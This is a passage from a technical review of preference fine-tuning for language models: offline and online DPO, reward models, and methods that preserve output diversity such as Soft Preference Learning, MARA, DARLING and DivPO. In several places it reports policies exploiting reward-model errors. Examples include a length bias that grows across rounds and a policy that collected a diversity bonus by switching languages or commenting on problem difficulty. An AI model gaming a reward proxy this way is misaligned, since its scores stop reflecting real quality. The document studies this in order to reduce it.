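*Offline* training, such as basic DPO, uses a fixed set of responses. *Online* training uses on-policy responses, which are sampled from the policy as it changes, so it can correct new kinds of response that aren't in the fixed set.

Xu and colleagues tried to prove that this leaves DPO with more ways to fail. Their example resembles the earlier one with an unrated third response, except that the first response always beats the second and the reference policy never gives the third. A policy that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% minimises DPO's loss. RLHF cannot reach that policy because the KL penalty is infinite for giving a response that the reference policy never gives.

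The proof requires the reference policy to give the third response zero probability, but language models normally give every response some probability. If that probability were even slightly above zero, a reward model could fit the comparison and still score the third response highly enough for RLHF to produce the same policy. Online training only makes such a failure easier to detect and correct, provided that the reward model or KL penalty discourages the response.

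*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need better *coverage* than online RLHF, meaning data that better represent the responses a policy might produce. Without it, they cannot reliably keep the policy near the reference policy. One remedy is to sample from the current policy and directly penalise its KL divergence from the reference policy. Swamy and colleagues note that adding this penalty to DPO does not fully close the gap with online training, so weak regularisation explains only part of it.

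In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of sampling by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. An 11-billion-parameter model supplied the ground-truth preferences. The offline policies, with 770 million parameters, trained on pairs labelled by this model. The online policies trained on their own responses, labelled by a 770-million-parameter proxy model trained on the same pairs.

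Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training on four datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Online training generally gave higher win rates at the same KL divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on every dataset. The team had tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, so the tuning favoured offline training. Both kinds of policy eventually overoptimised.

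Tang and colleagues then tested whether the online policies did better only because they had seen a wider range of responses. They saved every labelled pair from an online run and used them for offline training. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, since every update is the same. Shuffling them keeps the same range of responses, but the policy no longer trains on each response at the stage when it was written. The shuffled data gave little improvement over the ordinary offline data, except on the chat dataset. Slight shuffling did no harm, so the responses only need to be roughly up to date.

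Higher-quality responses did not close the gap either. Offline training on response pairs generated by the final online policy barely improved on the SFT model, even though the 11-billion-parameter model had labelled the pairs. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, the starting point for training. The gap shrank only slowly as policy size increased, up to 11 billion parameters.

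The online policies wrote better responses but were worse at ranking responses. On the original preference pairs, the offline policies' implicit rewards were 60% to 70% accurate, while the online policies' were less than 50% accurate. Online training keeps changing the pairs that the policy learns to rank, so it does not produce a good classifier for any fixed set.

On-policy data are less useful when the reference policy already produces good responses often. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) varied how many responses PPO collected before updating the policy. When it collected more, more of the updates used responses from an outdated policy. Fresher data made training faster and better when the true reward favoured the shortest possible response, which the reference policy rarely wrote, but made almost no difference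 when the reward favoured responses of average length.

Tajwar and colleagues also showed theoretically that on-policy reinforcement learning, and some losses that push down rejected responses, can quickly concentrate probability on a subset of the good responses, while supervised training on preferred responses spreads it over all of them. They attribute the better rewards to this concentration, but it could also make the policy's outputs less varied, with either PPO or a DPO-type objective.

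### Online and iterative DPO

DPO can use on-policy data if something other than the original labels ranks the new responses. A typical procedure has five steps:

1. Fit a reward model to the original preference pairs, or choose another judge.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Score the responses, and treat the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.
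4. Train on these new pairs with the DPO loss, using the policy that wrote them as the reference policy.
5. Return to the second step with the updated policy.

*Iterative DPO* samples new responses in a few large rounds, while *online DPO* usually samples more often, though researchers use both names loosely. Swamy and colleagues ran one round with 25 responses per prompt, Xu and colleagues ran four rounds, and Tang and colleagues sampled new pairs for every update. If the reference policy changes each round, $\beta$ limits how far the policy moves in that round but not its total distance from the original SFT model.

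This procedure brings back an explicit reward model, or another judge, whose errors the policy can exploit. If the scores of 25 responses follow a normal distribution, the highest and lowest differ by 3.9 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.1 for two responses chosen at random. The wider gap usually makes the preference label more reliable, but the reward model's largest errors also tend to appear at the extremes. A bias towards length can therefore grow from round to round, as it can with PPO.

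Tang and colleagues saw this risk in their online runs, where the proxy became less accurate as the policies moved away from its training data, and win rates eventually declined. Xu and colleagues recommend carefully labelling new responses in every round, which would correct some of these errors but adds to the cost. On the programming tasks, iterative DPO did worse than the SFT model at every model size tested, even with nearly perfect labels from test cases.

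### Why a reward model can help

Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, so training a reward model first should not help. Sampling from the policy should not help either, because the new responses contain no new information about what people prefer.

To find out why practice differs, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO for both the offline and the online runs, with the same labels, SFT model, settings and number of updates. The online run differed only in that it trained on the SFT model's own responses, ranked by a reward model. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, whatever fraction of the data they used. A round of online DPO also improved a policy that offline DPO had already trained on the same comparisons.

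The experiments tested several explanations for online DPO's advantage over offline DPO. If extra samples made optimisation easier, sampling responses to more prompts should have helped, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate. If reward models were better at using varied data, the advantage should have disappeared when all the training pairs came from the SFT model, but online DPO still improved the offline policy. Better generalisation to unfamiliar responses was not a complete explanation either, because the explicit reward models were also more accurate on held-out pairs from the original dataset.

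Swamy and colleagues favour the remaining explanation, that judging text is simpler than writing it. To judge a route through a maze, a reward model only has to check that the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right direction at every point. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, a limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn a good reward model but not a good policy. Reinforcement learning can then search for a policy that scores well under that reward model.

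Two findings support this account. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. The advantage of online training also shrank or disappeared when writing was no longer harder than judging. It was only about 1 point for two-word summaries, and zero when the true reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. A judge that knows the human summary could copy it, so judging and writing should be about equally hard in that case.

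The results of both tests have other possible explanations, however. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, and the coverage account also predicts a smaller gap for them. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to predict overlap with summaries it was not given. It may have been too inaccurate to help any policy, in which case the result is weak evidence about whether judging is easier than writing.

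The account also does not fully explain why explicit reward models were more accurate in these tests, since Razin and colleagues found in their Hamiltonian-cycle experiment that a DPO policy can accurately judge responses it cannot generate.

The simplicity of the reward model does not explain the result of Tang and colleagues' shuffling test, in which the order of the pairs mattered even though the same proxy supplied the labels either way. Swamy and colleagues argue that on-policy samples are unnecessary in principle, because a sufficiently powerful method could compute the best policy from the reward model alone. In practice, gradient descent on a limited number of samples may still learn more from responses generated by the current policy.

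If their account is right, offline DPO should also catch up once there are enough comparisons to determine the policy directly. The gap did not narrow within the data they had, so this prediction remains untested. Their experiments used online DPO rather than PPO, so they are more direct evidence for using a reward model and new responses than for any particular reinforcement learning algorithm.

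### Using both methods in sequence

Swamy and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers of the most capable models almost always trained a reward model and then used it for online training. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were also trained with on-policy reinforcement learning.

Some recent open models are trained with DPO and reinforcement learning in sequence. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* recommended PPO with a large reward model, yet the Allen Institute later trained its Olmo 3 models with DPO first and then reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning stage, programs check the answers to tasks such as mathematics problems, while a language-model judge scores responses to general chat prompts. The policy can therefore still exploit the judge's errors on chat and any mistakes the programs miss.

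## Objectives changed to preserve diversity

DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy, so several groups have tried to preserve diversity by changing which policy is optimal. Some change the KL penalty, and others change the reward or how preference pairs are chosen. A few specify a distribution for the policy to match.

### Splitting the KL penalty

The KL divergence from the reference policy is the difference between two quantities. The *cross-entropy* $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is low when the policy's responses are probable under the reference policy. The *entropy* $H(\pi)$ is high when the policy spreads its probability widely. The usual penalty is $\beta$ times the cross-entropy minus the entropy, so one coefficient controls both. Soft Preference Learning, the method Slocum and colleagues propose, gives the entropy its own weight $\alpha$ (a letter that stood for typicality bias earlier):

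$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r/\alpha}$. Solving for the reward and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model, as in the derivation of DPO, gives a supervised loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

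When $\alpha = \beta$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is the difference between two implicit rewards, and the loss is exactly DPO's.

For any other $\alpha$, the optimal policy is DPO's optimal policy raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and rescaled to sum to 1. In the earlier example with three responses, the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ was 73%, 16% and 11%. Setting $\alpha = 0.2$ changes it to 54%, 25% and 21%. The second and third responses have equal rewards, and the ratio between them falls from 1.5 to 1.2, which changing $\beta$ in DPO cannot achieve.

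The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ acts as a sampling temperature for whole responses. Ordinary temperature flattens the choice of each token separately, which can change how complete responses rank by probability. Suppose a model begins a sentence with "Cats" 60% of the time and "Dogs" 40%. After "Cats" it writes a good ending 90% of the time and a garbled one 10%. After "Dogs" it chooses evenly among five good endings. The garbled sentence then has a probability of 6% and each dog sentence 8%. A token-level temperature of 2 raises these probabilities to 13.8% and 9.0%, which makes the garbled sentence more likely than any dog sentence. A sequence-level temperature of 2 raises them to 10.2% and 11.8%, so the garbled sentence is still the least likely.

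### Tests on Mistral-7B

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$ and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures, giving nine comparisons. In all nine, Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than DPO with a higher token-level temperature. In six, it also beat DPO with sampling methods that cut off improbable tokens. Its quality eventually fell as $\alpha$ rose, but even at a sequence-level temperature of 11, most responses made sense.

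For mathematics, they trained another version of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and sampled 128 answers to each of 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from the harder MATH dataset. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On hard GSM8K problems, Soft Preference Learning beat standard DPO by 10%, and DPO with a higher token-level temperature by 4%, when a problem counted as solved if any of its 128 answers was correct. It matched standard DPO's 128-sample result with 84 samples. Only some of the 200 GSM8K problems were hard, so these margins are uncertain.

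They also tested calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, on the multiple-choice tests TruthfulQA and MMLU. DPO made the SFT model overconfident. Sequence-level temperatures slightly above 1 gave higher accuracy and better calibration than DPO, and still higher temperatures gave better calibration than the SFT model had before preference training.

### Replacing the KL divergence

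Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, replaced the KL divergence in DPO with others from the family of *f-divergences*. Each member averages a convex function $f$ of the probability ratio $u = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the reference policy's responses. Their method, f-DPO, uses the slope of that function, $f'$, in the loss for one pair:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta f'(u_w) - \beta f'(u_l)\right),$$

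where $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. Reverse KL has $f'(u) = \log u + 1$, which gives ordinary DPO. Forward KL has $f'(u) = -1/u$. If the preferred response becomes ten times as likely, $\log u$ rises by 2.3 but $-1/u$ rises by only 0.9, and it can never rise by more than 1. Forward KL therefore gives the policy little reason to keep concentrating on a response that is already much more likely than before.

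Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF and sampled 25 responses to each test prompt. In the table, self-BLEU measures how much the responses' wording overlaps, so lower values mean more variety. The intermediate divergence lies between reverse and forward KL.

| Divergence | Accuracy on preferences | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Share of two-word runs that are distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
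| Reverse KL (DPO) | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| Intermediate | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Forward KL increased the share of distinct two-word sequences by 39% but reduced accuracy by nearly 13 points. Jensen-Shannon barely reduced accuracy but added little variety. All four runs used the same training method, so the choice of divergence accounts for the differences. However, the variety measures concern wording, and accuracy on preference data is only an indirect measure of response quality.

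### Giving every good answer the same target

*Mode anchored reward augmentation* (MARA), which GX-Chen and colleagues propose, leaves the KL penalty alone and changes the reward. It follows from their equation for when two responses are equally probable under the optimal policy. The developer sets a quality threshold $\tau$. Among the sampled responses that reach it, the one most probable under the reference policy becomes the anchor, $z$. Responses below the threshold keep their rewards, and any response $y$ at or above it receives

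$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big).$$

The bonus exactly cancels the higher probability that the reference policy gives the anchor, so the new optimal policy makes all responses above the threshold equally probable.

Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, each with a reward of 1. The reference policy gives the common one 60% of the time, the rare one 3% of the time, and wrong answers with a reward of 0 the other 37%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the standard optimum almost eliminates the wrong answers but keeps the 20-to-1 ratio between the correct ones, so the common answer gets about 95% of the probability and the rare one 5%. MARA raises the rare answer's reward to $1 + 0.1 \ln 20 \approx 1.3$, and each correct answer then gets about 50%.

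GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on chat prompts by training Qwen3-1.7B with a learned reward model. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO. A second reward model, not used in training, scored the test responses.

| | Training reward | Second model's reward | EAD | Embedding diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.9 | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
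| GRPO | 14.8 | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.6 | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.4 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.3 | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved quality and the variety of wording, but its embedding diversity was no higher than that of the ordinary algorithms and stayed below the starting model's. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward KL version shows a fairly clear gain. One possible reason for the modest effect is that MARA can only reward responses the policy samples. In a separate test on drug design, MARA found somewhat more high-scoring molecules on average, but they were not consistently more varied in structure.

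### Rewarding difference directly

Another approach rewards the policy for diverse responses. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced diversity-aware reinforcement learning (DARLING). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and a classifier predicts which of them mean the same thing. A response's diversity is the share of the others that differ from it in meaning. DARLING rescales this share, multiplies it by the ordinary reward, and trains the policy on the result with a version of GRPO.

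If two of four jokes about programming rely on the same pun, those two each have a diversity of 2/3 and the other two have a diversity of 1. A joke that uses the shared pun and has a quality of 0.9 then gets a reward of 0.6, less than an original joke with a quality of 0.7.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts and counted the model's distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a test of open-ended questions. Ordinary GRPO cut the count from 5.28 to 2.08, while DARLING raised it slightly, to 5.49. DARLING also had a higher length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval (55.2%) than GRPO (48.7%).

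Two details weaken the comparison. First, besides rewarding diversity, DARLING left out a step in GRPO that rescales the rewards for each prompt. Removing only that step from GRPO raised its win rate to 52.6%, which closed more than half of the gap with DARLING, but raised its count of distinct answers only to 2.28. Second, the classifier DARLING used to reward diversity was trained on the same human judgements as NoveltyBench's own classifier, so the test measures something close to what DARLING was optimising.

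In competition mathematics, where programs checked the answers, DARLING raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on a single attempt from 23.4% with GRPO to 26.9%. The share of problems solved in at least one of 128 attempts rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. Rewarding unusual four-word sequences instead of differences in meaning lowered single-attempt accuracy to 22.5%. The policy had learned to collect the bonus by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was, which shows that a diversity reward is also a proxy that a policy can exploit.

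### Rewarding curiosity

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus for each token. A small network tries to predict the language model's next hidden representation, and the bonus is proportional to the prediction error. The error falls in contexts that the policy visits frequently, so the bonus there shrinks. The policy gets no bonus for choosing the most probable token.

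Sun and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts with four models from the Gemma and Llama families. The curiosity bonus raised diversity above that of ordinary RLHF without lowering the reward model's score. But it recovered only 8% to 51% of the n-gram diversity that RLHF had removed from the SFT model, and 6% to 18% of the embedding diversity. With Gemma-2B, for example, the average similarity between summaries was 0.54 after SFT, 0.70 after RLHF and 0.67 with the bonus. The scores came from the same reward model that trained the policy, so they could not be used to detect overoptimisation.

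### Choosing different preference pairs

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO; Lanchantin, Chen et al., 2025) keeps DPO's loss but changes the pairs it trains on. DivPO samples a pool of responses to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. It then sets a distance equal to a chosen percentage $\rho$ of the range of scores. Responses within that distance of the highest score form a high-reward group, and those within it of the lowest score form a low-reward group. The most unusual response in the high-reward group becomes the preferred one, and the least unusual in the low-reward group becomes the rejected one.

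At $\rho = 0$ the method pairs the best response with the worst. If rewards run from 0 to 10 and $\rho$ is 30%, it can instead prefer a rare response that scores 7 over a common one that scores 3. Pairs chosen this way favour rarity as well as quality, and DPO builds that preference into the policy's implicit reward.

Lanchantin and colleagues measured a response's rarity by its probability under the model, by how common its words were in the pool, or by prompting another model to assess it. The first measure can favour long responses. *Diverse, not Short* avoids this by controlling for length when selecting pairs.

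In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before this training, the model named the person "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. Ordinary DPO trained the model to prefer correctly formatted descriptions over incorrectly formatted ones, while DivPO mainly trained it to prefer rare correctly formatted descriptions over common ones. The table gives the number of distinct names, cities and occupations as a share of correctly formatted outputs, averaged over the three. Its DivPO results are for the version based on word frequency.

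| | Ordinary pairs | DivPO pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 20.4% | 45.0% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 54.1% |

In all four cases, at least 98% of outputs had the correct format. The starting model scored 24.1%, but fewer than half its outputs had the correct format. Names repeat more often in a larger set, so the 24.1% overstates the starting model's variety compared with the trained models.

In a second test, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. With $\rho$ at 30%, DivPO produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, with a reward score 6.4% lower. The gain was smaller in paragraph-length stories written from these words. With $\rho$ at 10%, the stories had about 4% more distinct words than those based on DPO's lists and nearly the same reward. At 50%, they had 30% more, but their reward was about 7% lower. A wide threshold therefore increases variety partly by accepting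 worse responses.

### Matching a target distribution

*Beyond Mode Collapse* adds a term to GRPO that compares the policy with an explicit target. For a group of $G$ sampled responses, the target share of response $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is a temperature. The policy's own share, $q_i$, has the same form, with the average log probability per token in place of $r_i/T$. The extra loss is the average of $(p_i - q_i)^2$. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and $T = 1$, the target shares are 42%, 42% and 16%, however common each response is.

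Averaging over tokens weakens the constraint. Two 100-token responses with average log probabilities of −0.50 and −0.52 have almost equal shares, but the first is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable. Good responses missing from the group also have no effect on the loss.

The method improved results on hard planning and graph problems. When the problems were presented as images, its solutions reached 43.1% of the quality of a reference solver's, compared with 38.4% for GRPO, counting invalid solutions as zero. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 42.5% to 44.5%. These results do not establish that the policy's outputs were more varied, because they measure quality, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* also reports that the policy's entropy was lower than GRPO's.

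*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) reverses the usual roles of quality and entropy by maximising entropy subject to a quality constraint.

### Assigning the variety to numbered roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses mode-conditioned diversity alignment (MoDA) to train one model to give different answers under different roles. Each role is set by an instruction in the prompt, such as "You are role 3". The model answers the same question under six roles, and each response receives a diversity reward based on its embedding distance from the nearest of the other five. A response receives this reward only if its quality passes a threshold based on five responses from the starting model. Penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role. Without the role instruction, the model answers normally.

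In experiments with Qwen3-8B, MoDA had an embedding diversity of 0.48 on open-ended chat prompts, compared with 0.13 for repeated samples from the starting model without roles. Role instructions alone account for part of that gap, since MoDA's diversity was only 77% higher than the starting model's when that model was also given role instructions. Average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. Removing the quality reward and threshold raised diversity further but sharply reduced accuracy in the role-based mode. Without the diversity reward, outputs were less varied than those of the starting model with the same role instructions.

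The gains were uneven. On a task that asked for future research papers, diversity barely changed, from 0.16 to 0.18. With step-by-step reasoning, MoDA raised diversity on NoveltyBench from 0.26 to 0.80, but the quality score fell from 4.9 to 3.4. The variety also comes from combining the six roles, so a user who samples repeatedly from one role could still get a narrow range of answers.

### The target or the training method

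Lanchantin and colleagues' test with invented people keeps the loss and the starting model the same, so it can separate two possible causes of narrowing, the choice of preference pairs and online training on the policy's own responses. Replacing ordinary pairs with DivPO pairs raised diversity by 25 points in offline training and 46 points in online training. Moving from offline to online training lowered diversity by 12 points with ordinary pairs but raised it by 9 points with DivPO pairs. The choice of pairs therefore had a larger effect than the move to online training.

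Online DPO uses fresh samples, as reinforcement learning does, but it is a different algorithm. Results from reinforcement learning point the same way, since DARLING and GRPO sample responses in the same way but ended with very different counts of distinct answers. In Li and colleagues' experiments, DivPO, which does not use reinforcement learning, ended with 4.34 distinct answers, more than GRPO but fewer than DARLING. If avoiding reinforcement learning mattered most, DivPO should have kept more variety than DARLING.

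The ranking of these two methods differs between papers, though. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, DivPO had an embedding diversity of 0.27 on chat prompts, compared with 0.19 and 0.20 for two versions of DARLING. The two papers used different starting models, training data and measures. Neither included ordinary offline DPO in its comparison or matched the policies' KL divergence from the starting model.

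Supervised fine-tuning can also narrow outputs. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that the gap in variety between base and post-trained models can widen with model size. Its remedy is to attach descriptions of content to the training text. The model learns a wide range of descriptions in pretraining, and fine-tuning omits the loss on them so that this range does not narrow. This largely prevented the collapse on four benchmarks without changing any reward. The result is consistent with the finding by Karouzos and colleagues that the same training method can remove very different amounts of variety depending on the data.

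### When narrowing is useful

Preserving the minority's share is harmful when the minority labels are mistakes. If labellers choose the worse of two responses 20% of the time by accident, and the reference policy gives both equal probability, Soft Preference Learning with $\alpha = 1$ gives the worse response 20% of the time. This falls to 6% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.1% at $\alpha = 0.2$.

The right value of $\alpha$ therefore depends on why people disagreed. Slocum and colleagues got their best results with $\alpha$ between $\beta$ and 1, and suggest that noisy labels may explain why quality fell at higher values. They did not separate mistakes from differences in taste to test this. Asking the same person to judge a pair twice would help separate them, but most preference pairs have only one label.

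MARA, DivPO and MoDA avoid part of this problem by encouraging variety only among responses that pass a quality threshold, but they then depend on the reward to identify those responses correctly. In the earlier example with two correct answers, suppose the reward model also gives a score of 1 to a wrong answer that the reference policy produces 0.01% of the time. The optimal policy would give that answer about 0.016% of the time under the standard objective, but a third of the time under MARA, because the bonus cancels the effect of the answer's low probability under the reference policy.

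In practice, the policy would first have to sample the wrong answer, which is unlikely in a short run. The second reward model's higher scores in GX-Chen and colleagues' chat experiment also suggest that MARA did no such damage there. But a method that makes rare responses more likely needs a reward that is accurate on them, and learned rewards have the least data on rare responses.
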